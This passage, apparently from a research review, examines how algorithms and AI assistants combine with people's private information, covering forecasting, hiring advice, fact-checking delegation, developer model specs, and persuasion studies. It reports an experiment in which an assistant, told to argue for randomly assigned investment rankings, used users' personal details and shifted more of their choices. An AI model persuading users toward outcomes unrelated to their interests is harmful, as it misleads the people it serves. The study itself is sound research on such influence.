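Without her help, the remaining error would be 100. The table follows the pattern that Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove for their own models. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's random error about public information, shrinks with their random error about private information, and disappears for people who make no random errors. Someone who misreads the weather the same way every time does no harm, because the designer can find the pattern in past forecasts and correct for it. Controlled experiments with students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported these predictions.

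The manager can answer the question only if she knows which inputs the algorithm uses, so this arrangement depends on feature transparency. It also gives her an incentive to exaggerate. If she notices that the firm applies only 80 per cent of each adjustment, she can make her next one a quarter larger to compensate. She may also have reasons not to tell the firm about the festival.

Even with honest answers, a single multiplier has much the same fault as naive advice weighting. Suppose the sociologist lowers the professor's probability by 0.84 because of his hip cast. With a multiplier of 0.8, the formula still gives him a 17 per cent chance of going to the cinema. The designer could use different multipliers for different groups of cases, and the method of Alur and colleagues can help her find those groups, but a hip cast is too rare to have a group of its own.

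Firms often need a decision as well as a forecast. Flicker (2025), in *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms*, studies the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing demand. Suppose a newspaper costs the seller £1, sells for £4 and is worthless the next day. An extra copy is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is more than one in four, so the seller should order enough to meet demand on 75 per cent of days like this one. To do this, she needs to know how likely each level of demand is, but a manager usually has only a single best guess.

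Flicker's method, FIND, uses past forecasts to turn that guess into a probability distribution. For example, suppose a manager has forecast about 45 copies on 20 earlier days, and demand was 52 or less on 15 of them. When she forecasts 45 again, the firm should order 52. FIND did better than every other ordering method Flicker considered in eight experiments, over a broad range of conditions.

In the last four experiments, the private information came as images, colours and tones instead of numbers, and FIND worked equally well. This is promising for knowledge that people can't put into words, because the manager has to give a number but not a reason. But the signals were artificial, so the experiments don't measure how reliable a real manager's hunches are.

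FIND also separates what the manager knows from what she wants. She estimates demand, and the firm decides how much an empty shelf matters. If she always guesses high because she dislikes empty shelves, the firm will be able to see that in her past forecasts. But the firm needs a long record for each manager, and when a shop sells out, its records show only what it sold, not what customers wanted. The method treats a forecast of 45 the same way whether she based it on a festival poster or a vague feeling.

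### The algorithm gives selective advice

In court, the judge must make the final decision, but the designer can still choose what the algorithm recommends and when. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, described earlier, the algorithm can recommend either decision or make no recommendation.

A recommendation matters only if it changes someone's decision. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation to hire never makes a manager reject an applicant she would otherwise have hired, and that a recommendation to reject never makes her hire one she would otherwise have rejected. The value of a set of recommendations is then the value of the decisions she would make without them, plus the gain or loss from the decisions they change. So the designer should ask which applicants the manager would treat differently because of the advice, and whether those applicants are good. The quality of all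 applicants with the same recorded features is a poor guide to the quality of that group.

Their hiring experiment shows how much difference this can make. The 1,083 participants saw which role each of the 25 imaginary applicants had applied for, and the algorithm saw only a personality type from A to E. Either fact alone was enough to get 76 per cent of the decisions right. All the engineers were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. This is what the algorithms recommended for each type, and how often participants were right:

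| Algorithm | A | B and C | D | E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
| Triage | Reject | – | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | Reject | – | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The predictive algorithm makes the best recommendations for someone who will follow all of them. The complementary algorithm differs from it only for type E. We can work out from the published figures that three of the five type-E applicants were good, including both engineers, so the predictive algorithm recommends hiring all five. But participants could already see that the engineers were good. Only one of the other three was good, so it is better to recommend rejecting them.

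If participants had followed every recommendation, they would have made 72 per cent of decisions correctly with the complementary algorithm and 76 per cent with the predictive one. The complementary algorithm did better in practice because participants often overrode it for engineers.

With complementary triage, which sometimes gives no recommendation, a perfect reasoner would have been right about 24 of the 25 applicants, but participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm. When they had no advice, they seemed to hire each kind of applicant about as often as that kind was good. If 60 per cent of the sales applicants are good, someone who hires 60 per cent of them at random will be right less often than someone who hires them all.

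The experiment made selective advice easier than it usually is. Participants saw an on-screen reminder that the algorithm had no information about the role, and they could look up how role, personality type and quality were related. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly, and the differences between algorithms were largely insignificant in this group. The researchers also knew in advance that people would recognise the good engineers, whereas real designers seldom know so much about their users' private information.

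McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose a method that uses only records of what people decided before they had an algorithm. For applicants with the same recorded features, the algorithm recommends hiring if enough of those the manager rejected would have been good hires, and recommends rejecting if enough of those she hired turned out badly. Otherwise, it gives no recommendation.

How many is enough depends on whether the manager changes her mind in the right cases. Suppose she has rejected 100 similar applicants, 30 of whom would have been good, and the algorithm now recommends hiring all of them. If her private information leads her to follow this advice for 60 per cent of the good applicants and 20 per cent of the bad ones, she hires 18 good employees and 14 bad ones. If she follows it for 60 per cent of both groups, she hires 18 good employees and 42 bad ones.

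The designer has to assume a minimum for the ratio between these two rates, which McLaughlin and Spiess call κ. In the first case it is 3, and in the second it is 1. If hiring a bad applicant costs as much as missing a good one, the recommendation is worth making when the share of mistakes among the manager's past decisions is at least

1 / (1 + κ)

This is 25 per cent when κ is 3 and 50 per cent when κ is 1. A designer who fears that people will follow advice in the wrong cases should assume a κ below 1 and recommend less often.

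The method also assumes that having the algorithm doesn't worsen the decisions people still make for themselves. This assumption could fail if people investigate less once they have advice, like the doctor who stopped looking for mild cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the method gives the best result in the worst case that these assumptions allow.

But a designer can't estimate κ from records of unaided decisions. When McLaughlin and Spiess applied the method to the participants who had no algorithm, the recommendations depended on κ. Judging from their figures, the method would reproduce the complementary algorithm, which was the most successful, only if the designer assumed a κ of at least about 4. The method also requires the designer to know how rejected applicants would have performed, which is the selective labels problem again.

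A designer who can experiment could instead try several sets of recommendations at random and keep whichever recommendation worked best for each type of applicant. In the November 2026 version of their paper, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this works if people's response to a recommendation doesn't depend on what the algorithm recommends in other cases. Their own data cast doubt on that condition. Choosing the best recommendation for each personality type produces the triage algorithm, so if the condition held, that algorithm should have been at least as accurate as any other. But participants using it were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 per cent for those using the complementary algorithm, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. A designer should therefore test the complete set of recommendations before relying on it.

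### Each case goes to a person or to the algorithm

The designer can also avoid the problem of combining two opinions by letting the algorithm decide some cases alone. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to choose these cases and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not.

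The method depends on one curve, V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of truth at x. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 0.9, for instance, it is right 90 per cent of the time. The designer should leave a case to the AI when the AI's accuracy at x is higher than V(x).

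Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the curve from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62 per cent of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and leave the rest to people.

The researchers then tested five policies on new participants:

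| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probabilities | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probabilities | 74.9% |

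The AI alone would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time, so dividing the cases did better than either people or the AI alone. It also cut the time people spent by about 55 per cent. In the cases people still decided, showing them the AI's probabilities added almost nothing. The radiology experiment had led to a similar recommendation, that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI.

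To predict how untested policies will perform, the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. If so, they should do equally well whether the AI reports 0.7 or reports that its estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The assumption may fail if people and the AI rely on much the same evidence. In the experiment it nearly held, and the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People without AI help did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them.

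The researchers also calculated that a formula using both the AI's probabilities and people's own estimates for every statement could reach 75.3 per cent accuracy, only 0.4 percentage points better than the best policy they tested. So for these statements, not asking people about the cases in which the AI was confident reduced accuracy only slightly.

The same may not be true when people have rare but decisive information. The professor's probability of 0.84 is in the range that the fact-checking rule would leave to the algorithm, so nobody would ask the sociologist about the hip cast. Estimating V(x) would not reveal the problem either, because if one person in 1,000 wears a cast, knowing about it can raise people's average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

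### When the person has different goals

The participants in the fact-checking experiment earned more for correct answers, so they largely shared the designer's goal, apart from the effort involved. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies a designer whose user has private information but wants something different. Xu's example is the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The agency automatically accepts a report for further action if its risk score exceeds certain thresholds. Otherwise, a social worker decides.

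Suppose the agency wants to investigate whenever the chance of maltreatment is at least 30 per cent. It gains 7 points from investigating a real case and loses 3 from investigating a false report, so it breaks even at 30 per cent. The worker finds investigations burdensome and starts one only if she thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent.

If the agency investigated 100 reports with a score of 40 per cent, it would get 40 × 7 − 60 × 3 = 100 points. Suppose that what the worker hears from callers raises the chance to 70 per cent for half of these reports and lowers it to 10 per cent for the rest. If she investigates the first half and drops the others, the agency gets 35 × 7 − 15 × 3 = 200 points. The agency should let her decide, because it would agree with both choices if it knew what she knows.

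Xu proves that, in general, handing over a decision beats keeping it only if the person's private information can lead her to either choice and the designer would agree with her each time. If callers told the worker so little that the chance was always between 35 and 45 per cent, she would drop every report, and the agency would lose the 100 points it could have had.

More surprisingly, handing decisions to a better-informed person can make them worse. Take 100 reports with a score of 60 per cent, which both the agency and the worker would investigate if they knew nothing else:

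| Chance of maltreatment after the call (half the reports each) | Reports she investigates | Points for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 55% or 65% | All | 300 |
| 40% or 80% | Those at 80% | 250 |
| 20% or 100% | Those at 100% | 350 |

In the middle row, the worker knows enough to drop some reports, but not enough for the agency to agree with her. The agency can avoid this loss by investigating all 100 reports itself, but only if it can choose whether to let her decide.

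A more informative algorithm can also do harm, even when the agency can take the decision back. Suppose there is no algorithm, and 50 of 200 reports are real. The worker hears something worrying in 80 per cent of the real reports and 20 per cent of the false ones, which makes 40 real reports and 30 false ones. Of these 70 reports, 57 per cent are real, so she investigates them all, and the agency gets 40 × 7 − 30 × 3 = 190 points.

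An algorithm now correctly sorts the reports into 100 with a 15 per cent chance of being real and 100 with a 35 per cent chance. In the low group, the worker hears something worrying in 12 real cases and 17 false ones. Only 41 per cent of these are real, so she drops them, although the agency would want her to investigate. In the high group, she investigates 28 real cases and 13 false ones, for a total of 157 points. The agency can't improve on this by deciding for itself, because it doesn't know which calls were worrying. Its best option is to drop the whole low group and leave the high group to the worker, which also gives 157 points. This is 33 points fewer than it got without the algorithm's accurate information.

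The low score reassures the worker just enough that she stops acting on what she hears. Xu shows that in such situations the best algorithm often gives as much information as possible about one outcome and withholds some about the other. Here, it might single out reports that are almost certainly real and not distinguish among the rest. But Xu acknowledges that users who discover this may stop trusting the algorithm.

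The designer also has to know how the worker's goals differ from the agency's and how good the worker's private information is, and may know neither. The model also assumes that the worker reasons perfectly. Xu suggests that differing goals could explain why people using algorithms so often do worse than expected. Differing goals can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-checkers were paid for accuracy and still did worse with the AI's probabilities than the AI did alone.

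These results matter for rules that require a human in the loop. Xu cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and models this requirement as a duty to let a person decide every case. In the model, this duty makes some decisions worse. However, people can oversee a system without making every decision, and the model is less informative about these weaker forms of oversight.

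### Which arrangement keeps private information in play?

Selective advice leaves the most private information available to use. The sociologist sees the hip cast and makes the final decision, so she can act on what she knows, but she can also override the formula for bad reasons.

When a person provides input to the algorithm, what she knows counts whenever someone asks for it, although the algorithm may reduce the effect of a decisive fact. Past results determine how much weight her answers get, so her overconfidence does less damage. This arrangement works better for repeated forecasts with clear outcomes, such as sales, than for rare decisions whose results the designer may never learn.

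When cases are divided between people and an algorithm, people's private information goes unused in the cases the algorithm decides alone. Less is lost if their useful knowledge concerns the cases in which the algorithm is unsure, as it mostly did in fact-checking. But a broken leg can affect any case, and it changes the best prediction most when the algorithm was confident of the opposite.

A designer could let people take back cases that the algorithm would otherwise decide. This takes little extra work where someone deals with the case anyway. A surgeon examines the patient regardless of who or what predicts the length of the operation, and a hotline worker has already spoken to the caller. But a fact-checker would have to read every statement to find the ones worth taking back, which would use up much of the time that automation saved.

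## What changes when the algorithm is a conversational assistant?

People who use a conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can tell it what they know and ask again, so they don't have to work out alone how to combine that knowledge with its answer. A store manager who gets a suggested order of 30 units can reply that there is a street festival on Saturday, and the assistant can revise the number. It can also ask her first whether anything unusual is happening that week.

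The designer of a scoring tool with fixed fields can publish the list of fields. Nobody can publish such a list for an assistant, because its inputs change from one conversation to the next. They include what the user typed, any files she attached, perhaps facts stored from earlier conversations, and often instructions from the company whose product she is using, which she may not be able to see. Two managers who ask the same question may get answers based on different facts, and neither can be sure which facts the assistant used.

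### What the user leaves out

The developer still sets the assistant's behaviour before any conversation takes place, but the public features, X, now include everything in the conversation. If two users type the same words and the assistant has no other information about them, it has no basis for treating them differently, even if they left different things unsaid. Private information is now what the user doesn't mention, plus anything she mentions that the assistant fails to take into account.

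The surgery example shows roughly how much a conversation can help. One patient in ten has scar tissue. Suppose that surgeons describe each case to an assistant but mention scar tissue in only half of the cases where it is present. When they mention it, the best prediction is 165 minutes. When they don't, about one patient in 19 still has it, so the best prediction is 117.6 minutes. The mean squared error is 118, down from 225 for the algorithm that had no data on scar tissue.

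So the gap narrows on average, but not for everyone. If nobody mentions a patient's scar tissue, the prediction is now 47.4 minutes too short, compared with 45 before. If users usually mention important facts, the assistant can reasonably treat silence as weak evidence that there is nothing to mention, which makes its answer slightly worse for the people who forgot.

In most of the earlier examples, one person had the relevant fact and knew why it mattered. A surgeon will rarely forget to consider scar tissue, because she knows how it affects an operation. Many people who consult an assistant know much less about the subject. Someone who asks about a headache may not mention a new medicine because she doesn't know it can cause headaches. The assistant may have the general knowledge that makes the medicine relevant, but it can't take the medicine into account unless one of them brings it up.

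Users can also slant what they type, even without being dishonest, as they can with any algorithm that asks for their input. A manager who already believes that 30 is too low will think first of reasons for a higher number, and will mainly type those.

### What the assistant can do about a missing fact

The obvious remedy is to ask the user, which works best when the user doesn't realise that a fact matters. An assistant can also choose each question based on the last answer. Iakovlev and Liang treated this as an advantage that a human evaluator has over an algorithm with a fixed list of inputs, but a conversational assistant can do it too.

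Rare facts are still a problem. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of unusual circumstance, each affecting one case in 1,000. An assistant that asked about all of them would put a hundred questions to each user, and in nine conversations out of ten every answer would be no. A single open question, such as "Is there anything unusual about this week?", would cover all hundred, but it would bring out only the facts the user already recognises as relevant.

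Questions also take effort to answer, and even a small effort can put people off. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 participants could see a personal AI's forecast in some rounds if they typed a short code within a few seconds. They tried in 54 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 42 per cent when it had ten. Twenty of them did not obtain the forecast in any of the ten rounds that required a code. The tasks changed along with the length of the code, and typing a code isn't the same as answering a question, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an assistant should ask a question only when the answer could change its advice.

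When a question isn't worth the trouble, the assistant can state an assumption: "Order 30 units. This assumes no events nearby on Saturday." The manager can read this in a second and needs to reply only if the assumption is wrong. Such a statement resembles the reminders that Holstein and colleagues gave people who were predicting house prices, except that the assistant can pick the assumptions that matter for this request. The assistant can't state an assumption about something that neither its training nor the conversation has suggested, and a user who gets ten assumptions with every answer will probably stop reading them.

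Conditional advice goes one step further, such as "Order 30, or 45 if there is an event nearby." The manager gets the right number for her situation without another exchange, and she doesn't have to disclose information that may be confidential. But the number of possible situations grows quickly, and three yes-or-no facts already produce eight. If each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, three adjustments are enough. If the effect of one fact depends on the others, the user may need all eight answers.

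The assistant can also tell her what it has no access to, such as this morning's deliveries. This takes little effort and helps with facts that the assistant can't name in advance. But if the same warning appears under every answer, it may help no more than telling people the size of the training set did in the demand experiments.

At the other extreme, the assistant can lay out the considerations and leave the choice entirely to the user. This makes sense when the decision depends on what she wants, such as whether she would rather risk unsold stock or an empty shelf. But when it depends on a forecast, she again has to combine the evidence herself, which people do badly.

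Memory and connected files avoid much of this, because they can supply a fact the user wouldn't have thought to mention. An assistant with access to her calendar may find the festival there. But stored facts go out of date, and people may not want a company to keep them. Memory and connected files also create a new way to count the same information twice. Suppose the assistant finds the festival in her calendar and raises its suggestion from 30 to 45 without showing her the adjustment. If she assumes the suggestion leaves out the festival, she will add another 15 and order 60. She could have checked a fixed tool's list of inputs, but here she has to rely on the assistant's replies in the conversation to learn what the suggestion already includes.

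### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

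This is a sensible test because the assistant asks only when the answer could change what it does. The example concerns the user's goals rather than private information in the sense used here, but the test works for both. A manager's assistant should ask about local events if a festival would change the order, but not if the shop sells out of everything each Saturday anyway.

OpenAI also addressed the user's right to decide when it wrote, describing an earlier version of its Model Spec, that its models should help users "make their own best decisions". The models must balance not steering users towards an outcome with working to understand their goals, which includes clarifying assumptions and uncertain details. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an earlier version. According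 to OpenAI, users and developers can override most of its guidelines. A company that builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model could therefore tell it to answer without asking questions first.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

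Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, gives similar advice on missing context. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, without taking it too literally or too liberally. It shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

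A request can be clear and still leave out information that the assistant needs. Asked "How many units should I order for Saturday?", an assistant could answer without noticing that it lacks a fact that would change the answer. An assistant that follows a rule to ask when a request is unclear will question the user who cleans up her desktop, but may not question the one who forgets the festival.

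Anthropic is more explicit about who decides. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with, it can voice its concerns but should then try to do what she wants. One good reason for this policy is that the programmer may know something about the rest of her system that she hasn't mentioned. Voicing the concern gives her a chance to mention it.

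Anthropic also says it generally prefers to develop good judgment in Claude rather than give it strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation and following them rigidly can lead to poor outcomes. The designer of the surgery algorithm faced much the same difficulty when she tried to write instructions about overriding it. Anthropic instead lets the model judge each case as it arises. This improves on a message programmed in advance, because the model has seen the conversation and the person writing the message hadn't, but the model still knows only what the conversation shows about the user's situation.

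Users often reach an assistant through a company other than its developer. Anthropic calls this company the operator and lets it restrict what Claude does for users. In one example, an airline instructs Claude not to discuss current weather conditions, to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. If a passenger brings up the weather, Claude should tell her that it can't discuss it. But a passenger who doesn't ask may get advice about when to leave for the airport and never learn that Claude didn't take the weather into account.

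These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, but they aren't evidence of how often the assistants do so. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. Even an assistant that asks the right question may make little use of the answer. In the experiment on rating creativity, the language models made little use of added context.

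### Does context change the advice or only its appeal?

In June 2026, ChatGPT gained a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes how OpenAI illustrated the feature with two answers to the same request for help with saving money. One was generic and the other used the person's location and salary, but both recommended spending less and automating savings. Rahman and colleagues wanted to know how personal details affect people's decisions when the recommendation stays the same.

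The participants were 240 American adults who had invested in shares before. Each ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The companies were real but appeared only as A, B and C, with market data and arguments for and against each one. The software assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings to argue for, in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought.

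For half the participants, the assistant also received details such as their age group, job, income, household, location and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. The researchers separately varied whether the assistant matched its conversational style to the participant's personality, but this matching had no clear effect on the rankings.

When the assistant used personal details, 59.2 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent when it didn't. Their final rankings were also closer to the assistant's.

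The experiment can't directly show whether participants' decisions improved, because Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose three companies that were all reasonable investments, so there was no correct ranking. But the way the researchers assigned the rankings makes improvement an unlikely explanation. If the personal details had helped participants see which company suited them, they should have moved towards rankings that fitted their own circumstances. Instead, they moved towards a ranking that the software had picked without taking into account any of the private information they had shared.

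The effect was also narrower than the headline figures suggest. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company from 0 to 100. After the conversation, these ratings had shifted by about 27 points in favour of the assistant's first choice over its last, and the shift was almost the same with and without personal details. Perhaps the details mainly affected close decisions about how to rank the companies.

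Participants who got personalised arguments did not rate the assistant as detectably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, or its answers as better. They did say that the advice seemed tailored to them and that they felt more influenced by it, averaging 5.20 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.46 for the others. Noticing the influence doesn't seem to have been enough to prevent it. A company that checked for undue influence by asking users how much they trusted its assistant would have found nothing wrong.

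Participants with less investment experience reported feeling more influenced and gained more confidence from the conversation. They may have the most need to be asked about things they have overlooked, but may also find it hardest to tell whether the advice depends on a personal detail or merely mentions it.

Nobody in the experiment invested real money. The assistant also had instructions to defend its ranking in six stages using established persuasion techniques, and 26.7 per cent of participants changed their rankings even when it personalised neither its arguments nor its style. An ordinary assistant with no ranking to defend could use the same facts to change its recommendation, and that might well help. To test this, researchers would need a task with a measurable outcome and would have to vary whether the assistant receives a fact that predicts that outcome, much as Agarwal and colleagues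 varied whether radiologists saw the clinical history. They would also need a group in which the assistant mentions the fact but doesn't use it to decide what to recommend. Comparing this group with the one whose assistant does use the fact would separate the value of the information from the appeal of hearing it repeated.

### When people think that an assistant knows them

People may give an assistant more weight merely because they believe it has information about them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models this. A person makes a first estimate, gets a recommendation from an adviser, such as her firm's forecasting system, and may also consult a personal AI. She believes the quantity she is estimating has a common part, which the adviser and the AI can both estimate, and a personal part, which only the AI has information about.

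Let η be the share of her uncertainty that she attributes to the personal part. Let a be how precise she thinks the adviser is compared with her own first estimate, and b the same for the personal AI, both measured as they would be if there were no personal part. Her final estimate then weights the three in these proportions:

own estimate : adviser : personal AI = 1 : (1 − η)a : [1 + η(1 − η)a]b

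If a and b are both 1 and η is zero, her own estimate, the adviser's and the personal AI's each get a third of the weight. If she thinks half her uncertainty is personal, the weights become 36, 18 and 45 per cent respectively.

These weights depend on what she believes the AI knows, whether or not it knows it. If the AI has useful information about her situation and uses it well, she is right to give it more weight. If it has stored nothing relevant, she still gives it more weight, but without any benefit. Suppose her own estimate and the firm's forecast are both 30 units, which is correct, and the personal AI suggests 50. She ends up at 36.7 if she doesn't believe the AI has special knowledge, and at 39.1 if she does.

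It is uncertain whether people behave like this. In some rounds of the paper's experiment, participants saw a message saying that the personal AI drew on their previous rounds, although the number it recommended stayed the same. The paper does not report whether the message made a difference.

The model also shows how an adviser might respond. If the firm can predict that the personal AI will suggest 50, it can recommend fewer than 30 units to pull the manager back. But it has to choose its recommendation before it knows whether she will consult the AI. If she does so half the time, these are the firm's best recommendations and their results:

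| Share of uncertainty she thinks is personal | Firm's recommendation | Her estimate without the AI | Her estimate with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 26.9 | 34.6 |
| Half | 18.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |

The firm wants her to reach 30 and misses in every case. When she thinks the AI knows her situation, the firm has to distort its forecast more, yet its mean squared error still doubles, from about 15 to 32. A manager who discovered that her firm was deliberately giving her low forecasts would also have good reason to stop using them.

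This assumes the firm is right about the 30 units. Perhaps the personal AI suggests 50 because the manager has told it about the festival, and the shop will sell 50. An honest forecast of 30 would then have left her at 39.1, and the firm's correction lowers that to 37.0, further from what the shop will sell. The firm can't tell which situation it is in, because it knows about neither the festival nor the conversation.
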